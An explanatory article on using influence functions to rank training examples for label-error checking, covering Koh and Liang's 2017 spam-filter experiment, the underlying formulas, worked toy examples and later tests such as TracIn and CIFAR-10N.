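# Finding mislabeled training data with influence functions: Koh and Liang's 2017 experiment and later tests

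## What is a training point's influence, and how is it computed?

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that most affect a regression. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and one of the uses they tried was finding mislabeled training examples.

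Labels often come from crowd workers, from users clicking a spam button or from another program, and some of them are wrong. A person who looks at an example can usually spot and correct a wrong label, but nobody has time to check every example in a large dataset. Checking a random fifth of the data will find about a fifth of the wrong labels. A useful ranking puts the wrong labels near the front, so that the detection curve (the share of wrong labels found, plotted against the share of training data checked) climbs steeply at the start. Koh and Liang flipped some labels on purpose in a set of emails and compared three orders for checking them. Ranking by influence beat both random order and ranking by the model's error on each example. The error takes almost no extra computation and influence takes much more, so influence is worth using only if its advantage is real and also holds in other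 settings.

### Loss, gradient, Hessian

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. For a training point $z$, meaning an input with its label, the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts that label. A spam filter typically uses minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the label: about 0.01 if it gives the label 99%, about 4.6 if it gives it 1%. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training points,

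$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

A training point's loss at $\hat\theta$ is its training loss. Ranking points by training loss is the obvious way to find wrong labels, but it can miss some. A spam filter that has learned what spam looks like should give "not spam" a low probability on a blatant advertisement, so an advertisement with that label should have a high loss. However, the filter was also trained on the wrong label and may have fit it, which would lower the loss.

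The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the point's loss rises as that parameter rises. It measures the point's pull on the model. At $\hat\theta$ the pulls of all the training points cancel, so the gradient of the average loss is zero even though most individual gradients are not. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The same pull moves the parameters much further in a nearly flat direction than in a steeply curved one, where moving them would raise the loss on many other points.

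The direct way to measure a training point's effect is to delete it, retrain the model, and see what changed, which is called leave-one-out retraining. Other emails support a deleted email's label if the new model predicts it as well as before, and give it little support if the loss on that email jumps. Testing all 4,147 training emails in Koh and Liang's experiment this way means training 4,147 times. Neural networks require even more runs per point, because two training runs on identical data give different models, so a single comparison is noisy. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), directly estimating the effect of each of $n$ points to within a standard deviation $\sigma$ takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ models, or around five million for 50,000 points and $\sigma = 0.1$. The paper reduces this to the order of $1/\sigma^2$ by training on random subsets and measuring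 a slightly different quantity, but that still requires training many models.

### Deriving the formula

An influence function replaces the retraining with calculus. Instead of deleting the point $z$, give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ be the parameters that minimize $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

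For small $\epsilon$ the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ for the difference and expand both gradients around $\hat\theta$ to first order:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta\approx 0.$$

The first term is zero, because $\hat\theta$ was the original minimum. The last multiplies two small quantities together, so it drops out. That leaves $H\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

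$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Giving $z$ more weight pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces its loss, $-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the shift larger in directions where the average training loss curves less. Every point already has weight $1/n$ in that average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which should shift the parameters by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

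Usually the interesting thing is a prediction, not the parameters themselves. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the loss at some other point $z'$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

To look for wrong labels, Koh and Liang set the two points equal and computed $\mathcal{I}(z,z)$ for every training point. Later papers, including *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), call this self-influence. A mislabeled point should score high because it is an outlier. Its presence in the training data lowers the loss on its own incorrect label, and few other points have the same effect.

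The sign causes some confusion. $\mathcal{I}(z,z)$ is negative (or zero, if the point has no gradient), since giving a point more weight makes the model fit it better. Removing the point does the reverse and raises its loss. It is easier to drop the minus sign and work with the positive number

$$S(z)=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

so that removing $z$ raises its own loss by roughly $S(z)/n$. The division by $n$ is the same for every point and leaves the ranking alone. A reader who goes to the literature should expect both conventions, sometimes in one paper: Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, define self-influence with the minus sign and then rank "in descending order", which taken literally would send the least influential points to the inspector first. They clearly mean the size of the score. Koh and Liang's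 own gloss is also a little loose. They describe the score as approximating the "error incurred" on a point after its removal, but what it approximates, up to the factor $-1/n$, is the change in loss. The error after removal is the held-out loss, and it equals the training loss plus that change.

As a toy example, let the model be a single number $\theta$ that has to predict the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with loss $\frac12(y-\theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient at the value 10 is $4-10=-6$, so the formula predicts that deleting it shifts $\theta$ by $-6/5$, to 2.8. The true new value is 2.5, the mean of the other four. The self-influence is 36, which predicts a rise in loss of $36/5=7.2$, while the true rise is from 18 to about 28.1. Both estimates fall short because the formula assumes a small change in weight, and removing a fifth of the data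 is a large one. In this model the gap closes as $n$ grows. Self-influence here is exactly twice the training loss for every point, so the two rank the points identically. The rankings can differ only in a model where the points have features, and the other data constrain the fit less at some points than at others.

### What the formula assumes

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the model has been trained to the minimum, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. It also assumes that the loss has second derivatives and that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Strict convexity guarantees that $H$ has an inverse and that $S(z)$ is positive. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies all of these assumptions.

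The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks generally don't meet this assumption, because their loss has many minima and engineers often stop training before reaching one. Some directions may then curve downwards, and the formula can give the absurd result that a model would fit a point better if it had never trained on it. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian $H$, just large enough to make every direction curve upwards. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for a small image network. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend damping the Gauss–Newton matrix instead, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature. With either method, the formula describes a somewhat different problem from the original retraining, so experiments are needed to test how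 closely its output matches real retraining.

### Avoiding the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. Even the logistic regression that Koh and Liang trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. With $n$ training points, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, which is too many for a network with millions of parameters.

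The formula needs only the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is a gradient, so $H^{-1}$ itself never has to be computed. Software can multiply one training point's Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without writing the matrix down. The classical conjugate gradient method uses such products to find the vector $t$ that minimizes $\frac12t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t$. At the minimum, $Ht=v$, so $t=H^{-1}v$. An exact solution takes $p$ rounds, though far fewer often give a good approximation. Each round passes through the whole training set.

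For large datasets Koh and Liang turned to LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed it for something else, namely training convex models faster. It rests on a series familiar from school algebra: for a number $h$ between 0 and 2, $1/h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$, and the same holds for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range. Start with $r_0=v$ and repeat

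$$r_j=v+(I-H_j)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_j$ is the Hessian of one randomly drawn training point, standing in for the full $H$. Each step is cheap and noisy. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, and on MNIST Koh and Liang used ten runs of 5,000 steps, fewer draws in total than the 55,000 training images.

LiSSA's series diverges if the curvature is too large, so the user has to scale the loss down first. The user also has to choose the number of points drawn per step and the number of steps. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows how to choose all three settings from the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue instead of by trial and error.

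### Why self-influence is the expensive case

To find which training points affected a particular test prediction, we compute $H^{-1}\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)$ for the test point and then take its dot product with each training gradient. The first step is the hard one, and we only do it once for the whole training set. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) lists this as one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

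Self-influence loses that advantage because the training point's own gradient appears on both sides of $H^{-1}$. No vector is shared across points, so each of the $n$ points needs its own inverse-Hessian product. (If the model is small enough to invert $H$ outright, one inversion serves every point.) Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, compared running times on a tenth of MNIST with a network of 800,000 parameters. Scoring every training image with LiSSA took 4,900 seconds, even with only ten steps per image. TracIn, a 2020 method that multiplies gradients at saved training checkpoints and ignores the Hessian, took 5 seconds with one checkpoint and 42 with ten. Their own method takes about six minutes to estimate and store the few directions in which the loss curves most. It then scores the images in a fraction of a second, but it discards all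 the other directions.

### Self-influence and validation influence

Using influence to look for wrong labels takes less computation if a separate set of examples with verified labels is available. Validation influence is the estimated effect of a training point on the loss over this trusted set. Computing it takes a single inverse-Hessian product, using the average gradient over the set. A positive $\mathcal{I}(z,z')$ means that extra weight on the training point would raise the trusted loss, so the point is harmful. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) uses this reasoning to look for flipped labels in text classification, and *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) scores training images by their influence on chosen test images.

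The two scores can flag different emails. A mislabeled email whose vocabulary no other email shares may have a large self-influence but almost no effect on trusted examples. A correctly labeled but very unusual email may also have a large self-influence, and an inspector who follows that ranking will waste time on it. Validation influence is less likely to flag such an email, but it requires a clean set, and its scores depend on which examples that set contains. Koh and Liang used self-influence because they assumed they had no clean set. This choice also makes their comparison with training loss fair, since both rankings use the same noisy data.

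### Origins in regression

Statisticians were scoring points by the effect of removing them long before the idea was applied to neural networks. Koh and Liang trace one form of it to the infinitesimal jackknife, which Louis Jaeckel described in a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum. The ordinary jackknife deletes each observation in turn, while Jaeckel's version shifts each observation's weight by a tiny amount. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gave a formula for how far deleting each observation moves a fitted linear regression, without refitting it each time. The measure, now known as Cook's distance, multiplies how badly the model fits a point by the point's leverage, which is how strongly it can pull the fit towards itself because few other points resemble it. Cook applied it to sixteen years of American employment figures. The year 1956 had the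 largest standardized residual, but 1951 was the most influential because it fitted only slightly better and had far more leverage.

The closest forerunner of the spam experiment was *Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016), from the security company Cylance. Its goal was to choose which of 2.3 million software files a human expert should examine. Wojnowicz and colleagues extended Cook's distance to very large logistic regressions by randomly compressing the features. The model classified 1,780 files labeled "clean" as malicious, and 133 of these were among the most influential 1% of all files, so limiting review to that 1% shortened the expert's queue more than thirteenfold. They examined the ten most influential disagreements by hand and judged eight of the files to be suspect or outright malicious. In an early version of the comparison with loss, they also found that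 influence separated trusted from untrusted labels more sharply than the squared residual did. However, they based trust on the software vendor's reputation, and a file from an obscure vendor can still have a correct label. Koh and Liang avoided this problem a year later by flipping labels on purpose, so they knew which ones were wrong.

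## What did the 2017 experiment find, and why did self-influence beat training loss?

Koh and Liang took their emails from Enron1, a dataset that Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras used in 2006 to compare spam filters. They trained on 4,147 emails and tested on 1,035. Their model was logistic regression, which multiplies each word's count by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the email is spam. It ignores word order.

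Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415, and trained the model on the altered data. Then they simulated a person checking the emails in order and correcting every flipped label. They tried three orders: highest self-influence first, highest training loss first, and random. None of the orders used the test emails, which served only to measure the filter's accuracy as the labels were corrected. They ran the procedure 40 times with a different set of flips each time.

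Self-influence found more of the flipped labels than training loss or random order did for the same amount of checking. In the first 5% of the emails (207 of them), random checking would find about 21 flipped labels, while a perfect ranking would find 207 and reach all 415 within the first tenth of the data. Self-influence also gave the highest accuracy on the test emails. Koh and Liang show both results as graphs and give no percentages for the curves, so it is hard to say how large the lead was.

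Luck in which labels were flipped can't explain the lead, because the standard deviation across the 40 repeats was too small to see on the detection plot. But all 40 repeats used the same emails and the same kind of model, so the error bars are no evidence of how well the method would work on other data.

Two facts about this dataset help to explain the result. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that a support vector machine, another linear classifier, got only about 3% of the Enron spam test emails wrong after training on clean labels. The words in an email therefore usually make its correct label clear, and a flipped label should stand out. The paper also lists 5,116 word features but only 4,137 training emails (ten fewer than in 2017). A linear model with more weights than training emails can fit almost any set of labels, so it can give even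 wrong ones a low training loss unless a penalty on large weights prevents this.

### Splitting self-influence into error and leverage

For logistic regression, self-influence splits neatly into two factors. Let $x$ be an email's word counts and $y$ its label, $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the model gives the label a probability of $\sigma(y\hat\theta^{\top}x)$. The probability it gives to the opposite label is

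$$q=\sigma(-y\hat\theta^{\top}x),$$

which is the model's error on that email. Leaving the penalty aside, the training loss is $-\log(1-q)$ and the gradient is $-q\,y\,x$. Putting that gradient into the formula for self-influence gives

$$S(z)=q^2\cdot x^{\top}H^{-1}x.$$

The first factor is the squared error, and the second is the email's leverage as defined for this model. Training loss depends on $q$ alone, so the two rankings can differ only when emails differ in leverage.

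The Hessian here is an average of $x_ix_i^{\top}$ over the training emails, each scaled by $q_i(1-q_i)$, which is largest for emails the model is unsure about. If many emails use a word, changing that word's weight would alter many predictions, so the loss curves steeply in that direction. If only one email uses the word, only the penalty stops the model from using the word's weight to fit that email's label. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to a point's removal. The other emails offer little resistance to the removal of an unusual email, so unusual emails have high leverage.

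The error factor $q^2$ also levels off for the emails that the model fits worst, while the loss keeps growing. If the model gives one email's label a probability of 1% and another's 0.01%, the second email has twice the training loss (9.2 against 4.6), but $q^2$ only rises from 0.98 to almost exactly 1. Self-influence therefore ranks the worst-fitted emails almost entirely by leverage.

Cook's distance splits in much the same way. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, Lee (2022) writes it as the squared residual times $h/(1-h)^2$, up to a constant, where $h$ is the point's leverage on a scale from 0 to 1. (The slides use "self-influence" for $h$ alone, which is a different quantity from $S(z)$.)

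Leverage can help only in combination with the error. The label $y$ does not appear in $x^{\top}H^{-1}x$, and Koh and Liang chose which labels to flip at random, so unusual emails were no more likely to have a flipped label than ordinary ones. Ranking by leverage alone should therefore do about as well as checking at random. Combining it with the error probably helps because a flipped email with high leverage pulls the model towards its wrong label, which shrinks the error that would have revealed it. Multiplying by leverage moves such emails back up the list.

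Koh and Liang give the formula but never test whether this is why self-influence beat training loss on the spam data. They come closest in an experiment on MNIST, where they trained logistic regression to tell images of 1s from images of 7s and estimated each training image's influence on a test image. Leaving out the error factor made many unimportant images look influential. Leaving out $H^{-1}$ made every training image with the test image's label look helpful and every other one look harmful, which was wrong in many cases. Both factors therefore matter for predicting a training image's effect on other images, but the experiment doesn't show whether both matter for finding wrong labels. Testing that would require ranking the spam emails by each factor separately.

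### A flipped point with a low loss

A one-parameter model shows how ranking points by training loss can miss a flipped label. The model is a line through the origin, $\hat y=\theta x$, and the loss is half the squared error. The training data are two points at $(1,+1)$, two at $(-1,-1)$ and one at $(5,-1)$. The last point's label has been flipped from $+1$.

The best slope is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, which is $(4-5)/(4+25)=-1/29$. The one wrong label outweighs the four correct ones and makes the slope negative. The line now fits the flipped point better than any of the others.

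| Point | Training loss | Self-influence | Predicted rise in loss if removed | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary point | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Flipped point $(5,-1)$ | 0.34 | 2.95 | 0.59 | 17.7 |

An inspector who checks points in order of training loss will check all four correct points before the mislabeled one. Ranking by self-influence puts the mislabeled point first, with a score 16 times as high as any other point's.

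The factor of 16 arises because the gradients sum to zero at the minimum. The four ordinary points have equal gradients, and the flipped point's gradient has the opposite sign, so it must be four times as large as each of theirs. In a one-parameter model, self-influence is proportional to the square of the gradient, and four squared is 16. The same argument works for logistic regression without a penalty. Fitted to these five points, it gives the flipped point a training loss of 0.53 and each of the others 0.73, and the ratio of self-influences is again exactly 16. Squared loss is more convenient because removing the flipped point leaves data that a logistic model can separate perfectly, and its slope would then grow without limit.

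The last two columns of the table show that the formula ranks the points correctly but badly underestimates the effect of removing the flipped one. Without the flipped point, the slope is 1, the prediction at $x=5$ is 5, and the loss on the label $-1$ is 18. The loss has risen by 17.7, about thirty times the predicted 0.59. Chapter *II* of *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial from the 2024 machine learning conference ICML, derives the exact effect of deleting a point in least squares, which is the influence estimate divided by $1-h$. For this model, $h$ is the point's own $x^2$ divided by the sum of all the $x^2$, so the flipped point has $h=25/29$. Its error after removal is its current error, $24/29$, divided by $4/29$, which gives 6, and half of 6 squared is 18. The influence formula leaves out this division, so it is nearly right for an ordinary point, with $h=1/29$, but far off for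 a point that has largely determined the fit by itself.

### A correct point that looks wrong

Because self-influence tends to rank unusual points higher, it can also put a correct label at the top of the list. Suppose the data has eight correct points, each at $(1,+1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, a flipped point at $(1,-1)$ with many similar neighbours, and a rare but correct point at $(5,+1)$. The slope is now $12/34$, or about 0.35.

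| Point | Prediction | Training loss | Self-influence | True rise in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary point | ±0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| Flipped point $(1,-1)$ | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.056 |
| Rare correct point $(5,+1)$ | 1.76 | 0.29 | 4.30 | 3.88 |

Training loss now ranks the flipped point first. Self-influence ranks the rare, correctly labeled point first, with a score eight times that of the flipped point. A better approximation would not fix this, because exact retraining also ranks the rare point first, by a much wider margin. Removing a point can greatly change the model's prediction for it even when its label is correct.

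Squared loss makes the problem in this example worse than it would be for a spam filter. The line predicts 1.76 for a point whose label is 1, and squared loss penalizes the overshoot even though the prediction is on the correct side. Logistic loss doesn't penalize overshoot. Logistic regression fitted to the same ten points gives the rare point's label a probability above 99.99% and the flipped point's label only 11%, so both rankings put the flipped point first.

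So a rare, correctly labeled email will score high in a spam filter only if it is also hard for the model to classify. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 5% to the flipped label of an ordinary email and 40% to the correct label of a strange one. The squared errors are 0.90 and 0.36, so the strange email will rank higher if its leverage is more than about 2.5 times as large. With thousands of word features, some emails probably differ in leverage by that much.

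Koh and Liang's paper includes a case in which correctly labeled data was highly influential. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon be readmitted to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 children under ten who had not been readmitted, leaving only four, three of whom had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. This was influence on a test prediction, not self-influence, but rarity produced it in much the same way. Inspecting the four children would have turned up no labels to correct, but it would have helped someone looking for gaps in the training data.

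Which ranking does better therefore depends on the data, and there is no mathematical guarantee that it will be self-influence. Self-influence has the advantage when the mislabeled examples are unusual points that the model has fitted, but training loss does when the mislabeled examples resemble many correctly labeled ones and the unusual points are correctly labeled but hard to fit.

Self-influence may also give leverage too much weight. In least squares, dividing a point's training loss by $(1-h)^2$, where $h$ is its leverage, gives its held-out loss and so exactly removes the point's effect on the model. Self-influence instead multiplies the training loss by $h$ and a constant. For two points with the same training loss and leverages of 0.01 and 0.02, the exact correction would make their scores differ by about 2%, but self-influence makes one score twice the other. Most points in a large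 dataset have little effect on the model, so the correction should be small.

### Why test accuracy may have improved faster

Inspectors can improve the filter faster by finding more of the flipped labels, and also by finding the ones that matter most to correct. Koh and Liang wanted inspectors to look at "only the examples that actually matter", and their formulas estimate which corrections would change the model most.

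Changing a wrong label $y$ to the correct one, $-y$, changes the email's logistic loss by exactly $y\,\theta^{\top}x$. The gradient of that change is $yx$, which does not involve the error $q$. To first order, correcting the label shifts the parameters by $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}yx$. The size of this shift, measured by how much it would raise the average training loss near the minimum, depends only on the leverage, $x^{\top}H^{-1}x$. If two flipped emails have the same leverage, correcting either one therefore moves the model equally far, even if the model fits one badly and the other well.

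Self-influence tends to rank high-leverage examples first, so correcting the flips it finds early usually changes the model most. This could lead to higher test accuracy than another ranking that finds the same number of flips. However, a large change does not always help. If an email's leverage comes from words that appear in no other email, correcting its label mostly adjusts weights that have no effect on predictions for the test emails. Koh and Liang do not separate the number of flips found from the benefit of correcting each one, so we cannot tell from the accuracy plot how much this effect contributed.

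### Limits of the design

The experiment used one dataset and one linear model. With more word features than emails, the average loss without a penalty is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. A penalty fixes this, so the model meets the formula's assumptions and is a favorable case for influence functions. In a neural network, the features change during training, so an email's leverage can change too.

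Random flips are also an unusual kind of label error. Koh and Liang point out that spam labels come from users and that attackers may corrupt them on purpose, but neither users nor attackers choose emails at random. Many people might report the same legitimate newsletter as spam, for example, and each wrong label would then help the model fit the others. If the first worked example had two copies of the flipped point $(5,-1)$, removing one would raise its loss by only 0.24, compared with 17.7 when there is a single copy, because the remaining copy would keep the line close to where it was. The two copies would still have the highest self-influence scores, but those scores would be only four times those of the ordinary points.

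The simulation assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake and that every check takes the same effort. A human inspector would probably find strange emails the hardest to judge, and self-influence tends to rank them near the top. The simulation also treats every original Enron1 label as correct. If the dataset already contained some wrong labels, a ranking got no credit for finding them.

The experiment's biggest gap is that Koh and Liang did not try ranking the emails by held-out loss. Training loss, which they did test, is only the simplest way to use the model's errors. In the first worked example, the flipped point has a held-out loss of 18 and each ordinary point has 0.57, so ranking by held-out loss would have put the wrong label first without computing a Hessian.

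## Does the advantage hold for other models, data and kinds of label error?

Many later experiments support the claim that wrong labels tend to have high self-influence. This doesn't show that self-influence finds wrong labels faster than loss does, as Koh and Liang saw with their spam filter. To test that, an experiment must also rank the examples by loss, but many later papers only compare one influence estimate with another.

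### Deep networks

The best-known test on a deep network comes from the paper that introduced TracIn, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn follows the training run and never asks what would happen if a point were missing. Each time training uses point $z$ to update the parameters, the loss on some other point $z'$ changes a little. The sum of those changes is the influence of $z$ on $z'$, and the influences of all the training points add up to the total fall in the loss on $z'$. Recording every update would be impractical, so TracIn estimates the changes from $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, with learning rates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_k$:

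$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

For self-influence, each term becomes the learning rate times the squared length of the point's own gradient.

The test used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The experimenters trained a network on the correct labels. They then changed the labels of 10% of the images, giving each the wrong class that this network rated most likely, so a cat might be labeled a dog but rarely a truck. Such errors are harder to spot than random flips. They trained a 56-layer network on the altered data and ranked the images by self-influence. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points, another method of attributing predictions to training examples. All three methods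 used only the network's last layer, which allowed the Hessian to be inverted directly.

The result is strong evidence that self-influence can find wrong labels in a deep network. But training loss was not among the baselines, so the result does not show whether loss would have found them just as quickly.

### Why scores from the final model fade

The CIFAR-10 network reached 99.6% accuracy on its altered training set, so it disagreed with about 200 labels. Since 5,000 labels were wrong, it must have fitted at least 96% of the wrong ones, which is bad for any score that relies on the finished model.

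The last layer shows why. Let $h$ be the features that the layer receives for an image, $p$ the probabilities it gives to the classes, and $e_y$ a vector with a 1 for the image's label and 0 elsewhere. The squared length of the gradient is

$$\|\nabla L\|^2=\|p-e_y\|^2\,\|h\|^2.$$

Once the network is nearly certain of a label, $p$ is close to $e_y$ and the gradient almost vanishes, whether the label is right or wrong. With two classes, raising the label's probability from 50% to 99.9% shrinks the first factor from 0.5 to 0.000002. The small differences that remain between scores may have little to do with whether the labels are correct, so the wrong labels may no longer have the largest scores. The TracIn paper warns that scores from the final model alone could be noisy, and recommends using checkpoints from the part of training where the loss is falling steadily.

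Training loss also goes to zero as the network becomes certain, so final training loss is a weak baseline for a network that has memorized its data. The average loss over the checkpoints that TracIn uses would be a fairer baseline. TracIn's lead over influence functions on CIFAR-10 may have come largely from using earlier checkpoints, and if so, averaged loss would share much of the benefit.

The paper's second label test used a smaller network on MNIST, and TracIn again did better than the other two methods. That network reached only 89.94% accuracy on training data with 10% wrong labels, so it probably hadn't fit most of the wrong labels. Plain training loss might have done well, but it was not a baseline in this test either.

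### Without the Hessian, self-influence is close to loss

At a single checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence is the squared gradient norm times the learning rate, which is the same for every point. The last-layer formula shows how little this can differ from loss. If the network gives two images' labels the same probability, the images have the same loss, and their values of $\|p-e_y\|^2$ differ by less than a factor of two, depending on how the network spreads the rest over the other classes. Any further difference comes from $\|h\|^2$, the squared length of the feature vector.

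In the 2017 spam filter, dropping the Hessian would turn $q^2\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x$ into $q^2\|x\|^2$. The sum of the squared word counts would replace leverage, so long emails would move up the list even if all their words were common. If this sum were the same for every email, the ranking would match the ranking by training loss.

Keeping the Hessian may not help much in a network that has fitted nearly everything. The curvature in the last layer shrinks along with the errors, so the damping constant $\lambda$ increasingly dominates the damped matrix. The inverse of that matrix then approaches the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$, which again gives the squared gradient norm. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, make the same point about heavy damping. They also compared validation influence with and without the Hessian on two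 small artificial datasets. The two versions almost agreed for logistic regression. For a three-layer network trained on 200 points, 20 of them with flipped labels, the version with the Hessian did not separate flipped points from correct ones, but the plain product of gradients did.

### Few errors, or errors in one class

In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) compared self-influence with three scores that use a trusted validation set. The first adds up a training point's influence over the whole validation set. The second averages the absolute values, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel. The third adds up the influence separately for each class and takes the lowest total. All four scores used TracIn's estimates and differed only in how they combined them. The tests covered three image datasets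 and three tables of numerical features, and the models included networks trained from scratch and large pretrained ones.

Self-influence was the best of the four methods when 10% of the labels were wrong and each wrong label was equally likely to be any other class. It did worse when fewer labels were wrong, and substantially worse when the errors were confined to one class, especially for networks trained from scratch. The comparison did not include ranking by loss.

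Part of the decline with fewer errors comes from the measure itself. Myrtakis and colleagues flagged exactly as many examples as there were errors and reported the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that are flagged. A random ranking then scores about 0.30 when 30% of the labels are wrong and about 0.01 when 1% are, so any method would tend to score lower on cleaner data. The drop for errors in a single class is also hard to interpret, because confining errors to one class reduced their number. But a drop would be expected if similar wrong labels reinforce one another.

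Myrtakis and colleagues also ran into the problem of rare but correct examples. In the tabular datasets, they removed most of one class without changing its labels. On average, the few remaining examples had higher self-influence than ordinary ones. In one dataset, self-influence after the first pass through the data identified every one of them, so someone checking the highest scores for wrong labels would have started with correct ones. The paper reports accuracy on these examples for only one type of model, which misclassified nearly all of them, so ranking by loss would probably have had the same problem.

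Trusted labels make errors confined to one class easier to find. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* describes a test on MNIST images of 4s and 9s in which a fifth of the 9s were labeled 4. Each training image was scored by its average influence on the test images that the network got wrong, a form of validation influence. At one threshold, the score flagged almost 90% of the mislabeled images and only 0.40% of the others. The wrong labels lead the network to misclassify 9s as 4s, so the mislabeled 9s stand out when training images are scored by their influence on those errors. Self-influence can't use those errors because it is computed without trusted labels.

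The same approach worked less well on chest X-rays. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and a fifth of the positive labels had been changed to negative. X-rays with flipped labels tended to score higher, but many correctly labeled ones also scored high. For one misclassified test image, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. Some of the others had odd patterns or artifacts, so the score was also high for some unusual images. The Hessian covered only the last layer of an 18-layer network, which may have made the estimates worse. Neither the MNIST nor the X-ray test included a ranking by loss.

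### Errors that people made

Yang and colleagues tested influence scores on datasets with real labeling errors, including CIFAR-10N, in which three crowd workers relabeled each CIFAR-10 image. The majority vote leaves 9% of the labels wrong, the first worker's answer leaves 17% wrong, and choosing a wrong answer whenever any worker gave one leaves 40% wrong. CIFAR-100N is similar but has 100 classes, and Animal-10N contains photographs of ten kinds of animal.

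They fine-tuned a pretrained 34-layer network, removed the 5% of training images that each method scored as most harmful, and trained again. Self-LiSSA computes self-influence using LiSSA's approximation of the inverse Hessian. They ran Self-TracIn on only the final model, which makes it the squared gradient norm. Their own method averages the product of training and validation gradients over five slightly altered copies of the network, so it needs a validation set.

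| Images removed | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| 5% by Self-LiSSA | 91.91 | 90.66 | 85.73 | 61.56 | 81.23 | 82.22 |
| 5% by Self-TracIn | 92.03 | 90.43 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 81.82 | 82.45 |
| 5% by gradient-product ensemble | 92.26 | 91.28 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

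The averages are better than most of the individual results. CIFAR-100N accounts for more than two thirds of Self-TracIn's average gain, and the gain is less than half a percentage point on the three versions of CIFAR-10N. Small gains are unsurprising where 40% of the labels are wrong, because removing 5% of the images can eliminate at most an eighth of the errors.

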